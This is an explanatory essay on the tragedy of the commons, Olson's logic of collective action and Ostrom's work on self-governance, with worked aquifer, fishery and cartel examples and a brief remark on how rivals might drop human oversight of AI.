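# The tragedy of the commons, collective action and self-governance, and what they imply for AI oversight

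## Shared resources, common interests and the terms of the dispute

In a tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource ruin it by overusing it, although they would all be better off if everyone used less. For example, fishing boats empty a bay, or farms pump an aquifer until seawater seeps in. The general question is whether people can restrain themselves when all of them would gain if everyone did, but each gains by not doing so.

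Much of the argument draws on the work of three American scholars. Garrett Hardin, a biologist, argued in 1968 that users acting separately will ruin a pasture open to everyone. Mancur Olson, an economist, had argued three years earlier that large groups fail to provide things that all their members want. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, spent much of her career studying people who shared forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. Many of them had made their own rules and kept to them, while others had failed. She accepted that the tragedy happens and wanted to know under what conditions it does.

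The dispute also bears on human oversight of AI, meaning people's practical ability to inspect, correct and stop AI systems and the decisions delegated to them. A developer or state that drops a human check may gain speed, while others share the risk. Rivals who would all prefer to keep such checks might then drop them anyway, unless they find a way to bind one another, as some users of fisheries and pastures have done.

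### Four kinds of good

How hard it is for people to limit their use depends partly on the kind of resource they share. Subtractability is the degree to which one person's use leaves less for others. A fish that one boat lands is gone for the other boats, while reading a weather forecast leaves no less of it for anyone else. Excludability is how easy it is to keep people from using a good unless they have paid for it or have a right to it. A baker can easily keep bread from people who have not paid, but nobody can keep people from using the air over a city.

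In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson divided goods into private goods, which are both subtractable and excludable, and public goods, which are neither. In 1977 the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom proposed that the two properties vary separately and by degrees, which gives four kinds of good.

| | Each use leaves less for others | Each use leaves others' share intact |
|---|---|---|
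| **Keeping people out is cheap** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Toll good: a play in a half-empty theatre |
| **Keeping people out is costly** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: a weather forecast |

A common-pool resource is one from which it is hard to exclude users and in which each unit taken leaves less for others. The definition also covers rivers and the atmosphere when people use them as sinks, which they overuse by putting too much in. *The Drama of the Commons*, by Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, distinguishes the resource system from the units it yields. It may be hard to control who goes fishing, but it is easy to control who gets the fish once a crew has landed them. Landed fish are private goods, and their market price is a large part of why crews are tempted to take too many.

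Both properties can change, because they depend on the technology and institutions of the day, as Paniagua (2020) stresses in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*. The standard example is the invention of barbed wire, which made it practical to keep other people's cattle off open rangeland. This had previously cost too much. A single resource can also fall into more than one class. A forest yields timber, which is subtractable, and flood protection, which is not, and cutting the timber reduces the protection.

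It is hard to exclude people from either common-pool resources or public goods, but people take too much of the former and supply too little of the latter. An idea, for example, cannot be used up, but if everyone can have it for nothing, few may be willing to pay for the work of producing it. Writers often treat the two problems as one, and Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, complain that "tragedy of the commons" has become a catchphrase for free-rider problems of every sort. Hardin wrote about overuse and Olson about undersupply, and a remedy for one need not work for the other.

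### Two farmers and one aquifer

A small invented example illustrates most of the theory. Anna and Ben farm neighbouring land and draw water from the same aquifer. If both pump lightly, each earns $10,000 a year. A farmer who pumps heavily earns another $4,000 from crops but also lowers the water table, which costs each farmer $3,000 in deeper wells and bigger power bills.

| | Ben pumps lightly | Ben pumps heavily |
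|---|---|---|
| **Anna pumps lightly** | Anna 10, Ben 10 | Anna 7, Ben 11 |
| **Anna pumps heavily** | Anna 11, Ben 7 | Anna 8, Ben 8 |

If Ben pumps lightly, Anna earns 11 by pumping heavily and 10 by pumping lightly. If he pumps heavily, she earns 8 by pumping heavily and 7 by pumping lightly. She earns more by pumping heavily in both cases, and the same is true for Ben. So both pump heavily and earn 8 each, though they would earn 10 each if both pumped lightly.

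That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. If Anna alone went back to light pumping, she would drop from 8 to 7. Light pumping by both is not an equilibrium, because either farmer could move from 10 to 11 by switching to heavy pumping. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for everyone involved.

Anna's heavy pumping reduces Ben's earnings by 3. This loss is an externality, an effect of one person's choice that falls on someone else and that the chooser has no reason to count. Anna pumps heavily because her gain of 4 exceeds her own loss of 3, even though the two farmers' combined loss is 6. The conflict exists only because 4 lies between 3 and 6. If heavy pumping brought in just 2, neither farmer would do it. If it brought in 7, both would pump heavily and earn 11 each, more than if both held back.

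Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. When Ben limits his water use and Anna does not, she benefits from the water he leaves in the ground and gives up nothing herself. Dietz and colleagues give the example of public radio, which people can listen to whether or not they donate. In a large audience, one person's donation makes no real difference to the programmes, so a purely self-interested listener gives nothing. If every listener reasons that way, the station has too little money to operate.

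Game theorists call the ordering of payoffs in the table a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects. Each does better by informing on the other, but if both inform, they do worse than if both had kept silent. Dietz and colleagues point out that the argument also assumes that self-interest is the only motive and that communication, trust and binding agreements are missing or ineffective. The assumption about communication may not hold for Anna and Ben, who are neighbours and could presumably talk.

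Suppose they do, and agree that whoever pumps heavily must pay 2 into a village fund. If Ben pumps lightly, Anna now earns 9 by pumping heavily and 10 by pumping lightly. If Ben pumps heavily, she earns 6 by pumping heavily and 7 by pumping lightly. Pumping lightly is now her better choice in both cases, and any fine above 1 would have the same effect.

It is easy to show that users would gain from an agreement to limit pumping, but somebody has to draw it up, read the meters and collect the fines. If two hundred farms share the aquifer, all of them benefit from a working rule, including those that did nothing to create it. Ostrom (2000) explained in *Reformulating the Commons* that making rules is therefore also a public good, as are monitoring and punishing, and people can free ride on each of them. Under the standard theory, people who cannot stop themselves from overpumping have no more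 reason to pay for a meter reader. This is the best theoretical reason to expect users to keep overpumping, which is why evidence of users who do pay for monitoring is so important.

### Open access and common property

Part of the quarrel over Hardin came from confusing open access with common property. Under open access, anyone may use a resource without restriction. Under common property, a defined group holds the resource, can exclude outsiders and sets rules for its members. The same pasture could be under either arrangement, or it could belong to one rancher or to the state.

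By the 1970s many economists were using "common property" for resources that had no owner. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that the term had a settled meaning in Roman, German and English law that included the exclusion of non-members. They wrote that calling the fish of the high seas common property was a self-contradiction.

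European grazing commons illustrate the older meaning. The season opened and closed on the same dates for all owners, and animals could graze only by day. Each owner needed enough feed of his own to keep his animals at night and through the rest of the year, which in effect tied the size of his herd to the size of his farm. Where overgrazing was still a risk, users received quotas, a practice the English called stinting. A quota might be one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese.

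The loose usage goes back at least to Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), which analyzes why sea fisheries yield no economic rent, or surplus over the costs of fishing. The label in the title was misleading, but Gordon's diagnosis did not depend on it. The economist Jonathan Karpoff reads him as tracing the problem to open access. Hardin's "commons" was likewise a pasture open to all. Frischmann and colleagues argue that Hardin confused a resource with the way people govern it and treated open access as the only way of sharing. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons.

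The confusion did practical harm. During the 1960s and 1970s many governments, particularly in developing countries, took forests, pastures and inshore fisheries into state ownership, partly because of arguments like Hardin's. Some of these resources already had local rules. According to Dietz and colleagues, the transfers typically made it illegal to enforce those rules, while the state often lacked the staff to watch boundaries and harvests. Users then raced one another for what was left, which was the outcome the policy was meant to prevent.

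The distinction between open access and common property turns Hardin's prediction of ruin into a question about how people get from the first to the second. It does not refute him, because limits on use do not appear by themselves, and a group that wants them has to put effort and resources into making and enforcing them. Nor is common property good by definition, and few of Hardin's critics held that every such regime was efficient or fair.

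### How the argument developed

Aristotle remarked that what the greatest number share gets the least care. Modern work on the problem begins with the English economist William Forster Lloyd, whose *Two lectures on the checks to population*, given at Oxford in 1832 and printed in 1833, compared cattle on a common with cattle in an enclosed field. Gordon's study of the fishery followed in 1954, Olson's book *The Logic of Collective Action* in 1965 and Hardin's article in the journal *Science* in 1968. Hardin credited Lloyd but, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note, did not mention Gordon. A bibliography kept at Indiana University lists only 17 academic titles in English on "commons", "common property" and similar terms from before Hardin's article, and 115 by 1984. Researchers in most disciplines were still working separately. In 1983 the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory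 body, appointed a panel on common property, and at a conference in Annapolis, Maryland, in 1985 researchers who knew particular fisheries, forests and pastures compared their cases. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) included a set of "design principles", features she had found in long-lasting arrangements. In 2009 she received the Nobel prize in economics for showing that local groups can manage shared property without central regulation or privatisation.

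Hardin had allowed two remedies, in which the state either restricts use or divides the resource into private holdings. Ostrom added a third, self-governance. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) defines a self-governed resource as one whose major users take part, over time, in making and adapting the rules. These rules cover who may take from the resource, how much and by what means, who must contribute to its upkeep, and how the group monitors its members and settles disputes. A resource can be self-governed even if its users do not make every rule, and in most modern economies local, regional, national or international authorities nearly always make some of them.

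The two sides are therefore closer than the slogans suggest. Hardin wanted coercion that people had mutually agreed to, and the village fund in the aquifer example is coercion of that kind. They disagree about who can bring it about. The conventional theory assumes that users are all alike, care only about short-term profit, never talk to one another and accept open access as a fact of life. Such users will not write rules, so the rules have to come from outside. Ostrom granted that the theory generally predicts well where users are alienated from one another or cannot communicate effectively, but she objected to applying it everywhere else. She wrote in 2000 that there was not yet a full theory that would contain the conventional one as a special case.

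## How separate users ruin an open pasture

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, asked readers to picture a herdsman deciding whether to add an animal to his herd on a pasture open to all. The herdsman keeps all the money from selling the animal, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. The animal also adds to overgrazing, a loss Hardin put at −1, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of it. He therefore adds the animal. Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons "brings ruin to all," because every herdsman reasons the same way about each additional animal, and the herds grow until the pasture fails.

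Taken literally, his numbers do not quite show this, because a gain of 1 and a total loss of 1 cancel out, leaving the group no poorer. The group starts to lose when the pasture is so crowded that another animal does more total damage than its owner gains. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture and one more animal does damage worth 3. Its owner gains 1 and bears only 0.3 of the damage, so he adds it, and the group loses 2 on balance. With N herdsmen and total damage L, the conflict that Anna and Ben faced over their aquifer arises whenever L is between 1 and N, a range that widens as the number of herdsmen grows.

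Lloyd had made the same comparison in the 1830s. In a passage that EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd* reproduces, he considered a man who puts more cattle into his own fully stocked field. Whatever the new animals eat is lost to his old ones, so he gains nothing. On a common, the new animals take their food from everyone's cattle, and only a small part of it from his own. The legal historian Stuart Banner found that the idea was already familiar by Lloyd's time and that writers were already applying it to overpopulation.

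Hardin accepted that an open pasture might do well for centuries, as long as wars, poaching and disease kept down the numbers of people and cattle, but he argued that trouble starts once life becomes secure. He took the word "tragedy" from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who used it to mean the remorseless working of things rather than unhappiness.

Pollution is the same problem in reverse, because people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. Suppose 50 factories share a river, and each can treat its waste for $100 or dump it and do $1,000 of damage, spread evenly over all 50. Dumping saves a factory $100 and costs it $20 in damage, so it dumps. When all 50 dump, each suffers $1,000 of damage to save $100. Hardin thought that private property could protect a pasture but that nobody can readily fence air or flowing water. Ownership could even make things worse,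 since a factory owner whose land runs to the middle of a stream may think he has a natural right to muddy the water. Hardin therefore wanted laws against pollution, or taxes that make treatment cheaper than dumping, which in this example means any tax above $80.

### Population and coercion

The pasture was an illustration. Hardin's subject was population, and he wanted people to lose the freedom to decide how many children to have.

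Hardin began with an article on nuclear war by Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who had concluded that the arms race had no technical solution. They argued that each side was gaining military power but losing security, and that more science would only make matters worse. Hardin defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and asks little or nothing of people's values or morals. Some problems have no such solution. For example, nobody can find a way to win at tick-tack-toe against an opponent who understands the game, except by cheating or violence. Hardin thought the population problem was of the same kind. Farming the seas or breeding better wheat could not solve it, he argued, because a finite world can support only a finite population, so growth must eventually stop.

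Family size is a commons problem only if people other than the parents bear some of the cost. Hardin himself wrote that if the children of improvident parents starved, the public would have no interest in controlling births. In a welfare state other people help to pay, and he asked what such a state should do about a family, religion, race or class that had many children to increase its own power. In 1967 about thirty countries had declared that decisions on family size must rest with the family. Hardin denied that families had this right and wrote that people must give up the freedom to breed "and that very soon". He did not say what law should replace that freedom. Frischmann and colleagues observe that he also did not explicitly consider a market solution, such as a transferable right to have one child.

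This part of the essay has not held up. Hardin wrote that no prosperous population had kept its growth at zero for any length of time, and he took this as proof that no culture had found its best population size. Japan and Italy have since gone from growth to decline without any legal limit on family size. But the reasoning about the pasture does not depend on its application to births, and most later readers have kept the reasoning without that application.

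Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience, which he believed would eventually eliminate conscience itself. He proposed instead "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) recalled that the essay began as a lecture in which he assumed, with Adam Smith, that the sum of people's selfish decisions would be best for the population as a whole. He wrote six drafts, was satisfied with none, and found that he agreed more with Lloyd. He scribbled in the words about coercion only after reading the text to family and friends on the way to the meeting.

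Hardin had in mind coercion that mostly stops short of prohibition. A city that wants drivers to use parking spaces sparingly can install meters and let each driver stay as long as he is willing to pay. Taxes have to be compulsory because voluntary ones would favour people without a conscience. For crowded national parks, he listed several options: selling them, or rationing entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He found all of these objectionable but thought the public had to choose one, because doing nothing would destroy the parks. He likewise considered private property with inheritance unjust but preferred it to ruin.

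He also saw that officials who manage a commons may be corrupt, and he asked for "corrective feedbacks" to keep them honest, though he did not describe any. A larger gap is that he does not address how herdsmen without a government would create a body that can bind them all. His examples of successful coercion, such as parking fines and laws against bank robbery, come from places that already had legislatures, courts and police, where a majority can bind everyone. Creating such a body invites the same free riding as paying for a meter reader on the aquifer.

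### Gordon's fishery

Karpoff objects to Hardin's claim that the problem comes from free will in a world of limited capacity. A rancher who owned the whole pasture would have as much freedom as Hardin's herdsmen and no more grass, but he would have no reason to overgraze it, because his own herd would suffer all the damage. Freedom and scarcity produce the tragedy only when one person gains from overgrazing and others bear the damage. Fourteen years before Hardin, Gordon had worked out how far people overuse a fishery under these conditions.

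According to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2023), he came to the question through fieldwork, after the Canadian fisheries department hired him in the summer of 1951 to survey Prince Edward Island's fishing industry. He found that landings had not risen in years, although there were many more traps and fishermen. Too many people were sharing the same catch, and most of them were poor.

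In Gordon's explanation, first published in 1953, someone deciding whether to take up fishing looks at what the average boat brings in and joins if that exceeds his costs. But the other boats would have landed some of the fish he catches, so he adds less to the total than he takes home. Newcomers keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing, and by then the fishery's rent is gone.

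The 1954 paper expressed this in algebra. The fish population P falls as the catch L rises, so P = a − bL. The catch depends on fishing effort E and the number of fish, so L = cEP. The cost of fishing is proportional to effort, so C = qE. Together, the first two equations give a catch per unit of effort of ac/(1 + bcE), which shrinks as total effort grows. Boats keep entering until it has fallen to q, the cost of a unit of effort. The model contains little biology, and Parent and colleagues show that the biologist Milner Schaefer connected it three years later to an account of how fish populations grow.

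### One owner, eight users, unlimited entry

Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker later ran laboratory experiments using a simple model built on Gordon's. Ostrom described them in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). In fishing terms, if all the boats together spend X days at sea, their catch is worth 23X − 0.25X², and each fisher receives a share in proportion to his days at sea. A day spent on other work earns 5.

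The average day at sea therefore brings in 23 − 0.25X, while one more day adds only about 23 − 0.5X to the total. The surplus is what the catch is worth beyond what the same days would have earned elsewhere:

23X − 0.25X² − 5X = 18X − 0.25X²

A single owner keeps adding days until one more day would add no more than the 5 it could earn on shore. Setting 23 − 0.5X equal to 5 gives X = 36 and a surplus of 324, the largest the fishery can yield.

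Now let eight users decide separately. A user who fishes x days earns a surplus of x(18 − 0.25X). One more day brings him 18 − 0.25X, but it also lowers the return on every day at sea by 0.25. He feels that loss on his own x days and ignores it on everyone else's. So he stops when

18 − 0.25X = 0.25x

If all eight users are alike, x is X/8, and the equation gives 8 days each and X = 64. This is a Nash equilibrium. Each user earns 16 by fishing 8 days and would earn 15.75 if he alone changed to 7 or 9. Together the eight keep a surplus of 128, which is 39.5 percent of the maximum possible (Ostrom gives 39 percent).

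If they had held their total to 36, each would have fished 4.5 days and earned 40.5. But any one of them could then have gained about 7.6 by fishing one more day, and the other seven together would have lost about 7.9. This is very close to the position of Hardin's herdsman, who gets almost all of the gain from his extra animal while others bear nearly all of the loss.

With unlimited entry, newcomers arrive as long as a day at sea earns more than 5 on average. This average falls to 5 at X = 72, where the surplus is zero.

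The same steps work for any number of users. With n of them, x is X/n, and the stopping rule becomes 18 = 0.25X(1 + 1/n), so that

X = 72n/(n + 1)

Putting this into the expression for the surplus gives 1,296n/(n + 1)². Dividing by 324, the most that the fishery can yield, leaves the surviving share:

4n/(n + 1)²

| Separate users | Total days at sea | Value of catch | Surplus | Share of attainable surplus |
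|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 504 | 324 | 100% |
| 2 | 48 | 528 | 288 | 88.9% |
| 8 | 64 | 448 | 128 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 71.3 | 369 | 12.7 | 3.9% |
| Unlimited entry | 72 | 360 | 0 | 0% |

Two users lose only a ninth of the surplus, so sharing alone does little damage here when there are few users. They catch more fish than the single owner does, but the extra catch is worth 24, and the 12 extra days it takes would have earned 60 on shore. A manager who aimed for the biggest catch would also fish for too many days, because the catch peaks at 46 days and the surplus at 36. With unlimited entry, the boats spend twice as many days at sea as the single owner's and catch 29 percent less.

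In Gordon's model, people stop coming when it no longer pays, so use has a limit, whereas Hardin wrote that each man is compelled to increase his herd "without limit". The surplus is certain to disappear, but at 72 days the boats still land a catch worth 360. Whether the fish disappear too depends on how cheap fishing is. If a day's other work earned only 1, boats would keep entering until total fishing reached 88 days, and the catch would fall to 88. Economists therefore distinguish economic overfishing, which wastes effort, from ecological overfishing, which depletes the stock. The first can lead to the second, especially where people have few other ways to earn a living.

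### What the result depends on

Users lose the entire surplus only under open access, but they can lose most of it even in a closed group. The eight users in the example lose about 60 percent of the surplus even though nobody else can join them. A group that keeps outsiders out but sets no limits on its own members has therefore solved only part of its problem. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, treat excluding outsiders and regulating members as separate tasks.

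The eight also act independently and never talk. In the standard theory, talking alone would make no difference, because even if they all promised to fish 4.5 days, each would still gain by breaking the promise. Such promises are called cheap talk. The assumption that the rules are fixed matters more. A fine like the one in the aquifer example would change the payoffs, but no user here can propose one. The remaining assumptions, such as a predictable supply of fish and complete information, mostly keep the algebra simple. Users who differed in skill or misjudged the stock would generally overuse it too, by amounts that are harder to calculate.

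### Cases that fit

The open ocean fits Hardin's account best. Feeny and colleagues call the depletion of whale stocks there the classic case, and they find that the evidence generally agrees with his predictions about open access. Many offshore fisheries had no limits on entry before the twentieth century. On land, hunters drove the North American passenger pigeon to extinction and nearly did the same to the bison. In such cases, people wanted more animals than the species could replace and had the technology to take them.

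The fisheries also support the point about closed groups. During the 1970s countries began to claim sole fishing rights up to two hundred miles from their shores. This kept foreign boats out, but each country's own boats kept competing. Governments often responded by limiting the season or the total catch. Hardin's later encyclopedia entry, also titled *Tragedy of the Commons*, explains that this failed to stop the waste because every crew still wanted to catch its fish before the others did, so fishermen bought more boats and gear than the catch required. A quota for each boat removes the reason to race, and Gordon's argument led some governments to introduce individual quotas that fishermen can trade.

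American oil fields show the same pattern on private land, because private property helps only if its boundaries match those of the resource. In 1889 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied the law of capture to oil, which meant that oil belonged to whoever pumped it up. Several landowners might have secure title to the surface above one pool, and each had a reason to drill fast before the neighbours drained it. They drilled more wells than they needed and recovered less oil. The remedy is to treat the whole pool as one unit before anyone drills. Wyoming required this on land leased for exploration, and extraction there was more efficient. Texas and Oklahoma left it to private contracts, which remained uncommon because they were costly to negotiate.

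Hardin's favourite evidence was a set of satellite photographs from 1974 that showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in drought-stricken northern Africa. The patch was a fenced private ranch with plenty of grass, while the open land outside was devastated. The owners divided the ranch into five parts and grazed one each year, so each part had four years to recover. The photographs are good evidence that resting the land protected it, but weaker evidence that the land had to be private, since any group able to enforce the same rotation could have rested its pasture too.

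Some open-access disasters also followed government interference with communal tenure. Feeny and colleagues point to sub-Saharan Africa, the Pacific Islands and the salmon rivers of north-western North America, where colonial rule broke up communal systems and overuse followed. State takeovers could have the same effect. Nepal's government nationalised the country's forests in 1957 because it was alarmed by deforestation. The forests then shrank faster, and in 1976 the government started to experiment with giving communal rights back. These cases support Hardin's account of what happens under open access, but they count against the idea that every commons starts with open access.

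### The English commons and the missing adjective

The best-known historical objection to Hardin's pasture example is that English commons were not open to everyone. Only people who had inherited or received a right could use them, and rules such as stinting limited what they did there (Buck, 1985, *No Tragedy on the Commons*). Buck attributes the system's decline to land reform, the industrial revolution and widespread abuse of the rules, and concludes that it was a successful policy in its time.

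Lloyd, on the other hand, was describing the England around him. He asked why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" and why the ground was so bare compared with the enclosed fields next to it. The two accounts need not conflict. Rules that had worked for centuries could have been failing by the 1830s, and the abuse that Buck reports would leave a pasture looking much as Lloyd described it. Buck's history shows that real herdsmen could be under rules for a very long time, so a shared pasture is not bound to fail. It does not affect Hardin's reasoning about a pasture with no rules, which he had asked his readers to imagine.

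Hardin eventually accepted much of this. In 1998 he wrote that, to judge from his critics, his weightiest mistake had been to leave out the adjective "unmanaged". He and Lloyd had analyzed only commons where people feel free to help themselves. He held that a managed commons might succeed or fail depending on the details, but that an unmanaged one was still certain to be ruined once people overused it. In his encyclopedia entry, he also grants that stinting had protected some of the old English pastures, and that even an unmanaged commons can work while there is plenty for everyone, as when the early American colonists hunted game that bred as fast as they killed it.

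The correction makes the argument easier to defend by narrowing it. If "unmanaged" means that nobody limits use, it is close to a truism that an unmanaged commons will suffer under heavy demand. Hardin conceded little about how a commons comes to be managed. He wrote that a managed commons was either socialism or private enterprise, and he classed stinting as socialism, although the people who kept to the stints might be the same villagers who owned the cattle.

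One of Hardin's own examples is a group that managed its commons without private owners or a state. The Hutterites, a religious community in the north-western United States, hold their goods in common and expect members to work according to their ability. Hardin reported that shame, a penalty members impose on one another, is enough to keep this going in colonies of fewer than about 150 people, and that above that size members begin to contribute less and ask for more. He thought that only a small group could manage a commons this way.

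## Why groups with a common interest fail to pay for it

Unlike Hardin's pasture, the goods Olson wrote about, such as a lobbying campaign or a strike fund, do not exist until somebody pays for them. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, although political scientists and sociologists of his time often assumed they would, much as one person pursues his own interest. If a campaign wins a tariff, every firm in the industry benefits whether or not it paid, so each would rather free ride on the others' payments.

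Mancur Olson's best evidence was taxation. A modern state can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and nearly everyone gains from the law and order it provides. Yet Olson observed that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions, and a trade association can draw on far less loyalty than a state can.

A member might still pay for fear that others would copy him if he stopped. Olson thought this unlikely in a large organisation, because one person's missing dues do not noticeably add to anyone else's burden, so nobody has a reason to react.

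### What one member stands to gain

Let Vg be what the whole group gains from a shared good, F one member's share of that gain, and C the cost of the good. The member's own gain V is F × Vg, and his advantage from paying the entire cost himself is

A = V − C

This is positive when F is greater than C/Vg. Olson presumes that the group will get the good if this is true of at least one member.

Suppose a campaign for a property tax refund costs 10 and brings the owners a total of 100. The ratio of cost to group benefit, C/Vg, is then 0.1, so the campaign goes ahead if at least one owner would receive more than a tenth of the money.

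| Group | Largest member's gain | Advantage from paying alone | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal members | 20 | +10 | Any one of the five would |
| Fifty equal members | 2 | −8 | Nobody |
| Fifty members, one with 15 percent | 15 | +5 | The largest member |

The campaign would leave each of these groups 90 better off in total, but the fifty equal owners do not get it. In the unequal group, the other 49 owners receive about 1.7 each and pay nothing. Olson spoke of a presumption because the five equal owners might each wait for another to pay, though he doubted they would all keep making that mistake.

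Even a group that gets the good usually gets too little of it. Suppose the owners can win several points of tax relief, each worth 100 to the group. The first costs 10, the second another 20, the third another 30, and so on. The group gains from every point up to the ninth, which costs 90, and would break even on the tenth. But the owner with 15 percent gains only 15 from each point, so he buys the first and stops, and nobody else buys a second. The owners gain a net 90 when they could have had 450.

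In Olson's notation, T is the amount of the good, C is its cost, Vg is its value to the group, and F is one member's share of that value. A member acting alone stops at F(dVg/dT) = dC/dT, while the group does best at dVg/dT = dC/dT. The two amounts match only if members split the cost of each further unit in the same proportions as its benefit. An owner with 15 percent of the benefit would then pay 13.5 towards the ninth point and gain 15, and every other owner would come out ahead too. Many contracts don't split costs this way. A tenant farmer who buys all the fertilizer but keeps half the crop will stop buying when another dollar's worth adds less than two dollars to the harvest.

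One large owner paying for 49 others is an example of what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He regretted the word's moral overtones and meant only that burdens and benefits are out of proportion. He thought this could help explain why large countries pay more than their share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. A large member can threaten to cut its contribution unless the small ones pay more, but they have little reason to believe the threat, because carrying it out would hurt the large member more than it would hurt them. The imbalance is limited, because a member that has already spent heavily becomes less willing to spend more, while those who got the good free are richer for it and may want to buy some themselves.

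### Whether anyone notices a missing contribution

Olson sorted groups by how much one member matters. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone, as in the group of five owners and the group of fifty unequal owners. A latent group is so large that nobody would notice whether any one member contributed. An intermediate group lies between the two, such as twelve equal owners. Each would gain about 8.3 from the refund campaign, so none would pay the full cost of 10 alone, but two who split it would each come out 3.3 ahead. Each would do better if two others paid, and Olson thought theory could not be used to predict whether such a group would succeed.

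In theory, six of the fifty equal owners could also split the cost and each gain a third of a unit. But the six would gain only 2 units in total, and finding one another, agreeing on shares and collecting the money could easily cost more than that. Olson counted this cost of organising as one of three separate handicaps of large groups, along with each member's smaller share of the benefit and the lower chance that a small subset will gain enough to cover the cost.

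One of Olson's critics suggested that a large organisation could ask its members for pledges and stop providing the good unless nearly everyone signed. Olson replied that a member would still have no reason to sign unless his own pledge decided whether the good was provided. If the rule required every member to sign, each could hold out for a bribe.

Shareholders in a company with thousands of owners are an example of a latent group. They have the legal power to dismiss bad managers, but a shareholder who spent money trying to do so would see nearly all the benefit go to the others. Olson noted that most such attempts start with people who want to run the company themselves. He also cited the sociologist John James, who found that subgroups that took action in a large bank averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because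 a bank may make a committee large when it wants to hear many opinions.

### Firms that all want a higher price

Olson compared members of a large group with firms in a competitive market. All the firms want a high price, but each also wants to sell as much as it can, and the price falls as they sell more.

Suppose ten firms each sell 100 units at $10, and every 10 units withheld raise the price by 40 cents. Assume, as Olson does, that production costs nothing. Each firm can keep selling 100 units or cut back to 90.

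| Firms that cut back | Price | Revenue of a firm that cuts back | Revenue of a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | – | $1,000 |
| One | $10.40 | $936 | $1,040 |
| Nine | $13.60 | $1,224 | $1,360 |
| All ten | $14.00 | $1,260 | – |

If all ten cut back, each earns $260 more than before. But a firm that cuts back alone loses $64, and if the other nine have cut back, the tenth earns $100 more by not cutting back. So no firm cuts back, for the same reason that Anna and Ben both pumped heavily.

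A large enough firm would act differently. The elasticity of demand, E, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. In the example, withholding 1 percent of the industry's output raises the price by 4 percent, so E is a quarter. A firm with a tenth of the market would have to give up 10 percent of its own sales to withhold that much, so its revenue would fall. A firm with 40 percent of the market would have to give up only 2.5 percent. If it sold 390 units instead of 400, its revenue would rise from $4,000 to $4,056.

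The general rule follows from the firm's revenue, its sales Sᵢ times the price T. This peaks where

Sᵢ + T(dSᵢ/dT) = 0

If the other firms keep their output fixed, the firm's own cut is the whole change in the industry's sales Sg, so dSᵢ/dT equals −E × Sg/T. The firm's sales are F × Sg, where F is now its market share, and the equation becomes

Sg(F − E) = 0

A firm therefore has a reason to restrict output only if its market share is at least as large as the elasticity of demand. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, the elasticity would have to be a thousandth or less, so withholding 1 percent of supply would have to raise the price by at least 1,000 percent. Olson pointed out that the nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot had analyzed markets this way, and Olson treated that analysis as a special case of his own theory. The model of the fishery with eight users works the same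 way.

The firms could ask the government for a tariff or a guaranteed price, and many industries do. But lobbying takes money and time, and a firm too small to gain from cutting its own output is also too small to gain from paying for the campaign. The firms also can't rely on social disapproval to restrain those who sell too much. Olson observed that in farming communities the farmer who sells the most, and so does the most to lower the price, usually has the highest status.

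Their customers pay $10 instead of $14. Only a group's members share its common interest, so society may be better off when the group fails to organise.

### Why cartels want fewer firms and lobbies want more members

Firms in a market want fewer competitors, while a lobby usually welcomes anyone who will join. Olson traced the difference to the kind of good each group seeks. Customers will buy only so many units at a given high price, so each unit one firm sells is one the others cannot. Olson therefore called the high price an exclusive collective good. A tax cut for an industry is an inclusive one, because another firm can enjoy it without taking anything from the rest and may help pay for the campaign. The same firms can therefore want fewer competitors when they fix prices and more allies when they lobby. Labour unions have both motives at once, since they call for the solidarity of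 all workers but limit the number of apprentices.

The two kinds of good also need different degrees of cooperation. A lobby can succeed even if many beneficiaries stay out, but a cartel, an agreement among firms to keep prices up, usually needs every firm that remains in the market. In the example, the tenth firm would earn $1,360 by selling its usual 100 units, and if it could expand cheaply, it would take still more of the others' customers. Each firm can therefore demand a larger share in return for cooperating, and the bargaining can wreck the agreement. A holdout does less damage if its costs rise steeply as it expands.

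### Selective incentives

Large groups do sometimes act, which Olson attributed to selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. To work, these must outweigh the member's share of the cost. They can be financial or social, as when friends shun someone who doesn't contribute. Social pressure works mostly in groups small enough for people to know one another, so a large organisation that relies on it has to be a federation of small groups.

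Guilt can work in the same way if only those who fail to contribute feel it. Olson left such moral motives out of his explanations because nobody can prove what moved a person to act, and a theory that relied on them might be untestable. He also claimed that even an unselfish person would not contribute to a latent group, because the effort would be as futile as trying to hold back a flood with a pail. This claim is less convincing, because the firm that cut back alone in the example lost $64 but gave its nine rivals a total of $360. Spreading that $360 over a thousand firms would make each firm's gain harder to notice but would not reduce the total. Someone who cared about the others' gains as much as his own would therefore have a reason to make the sacrifice, so the theory depends more on self-interest than Olson acknowledged.

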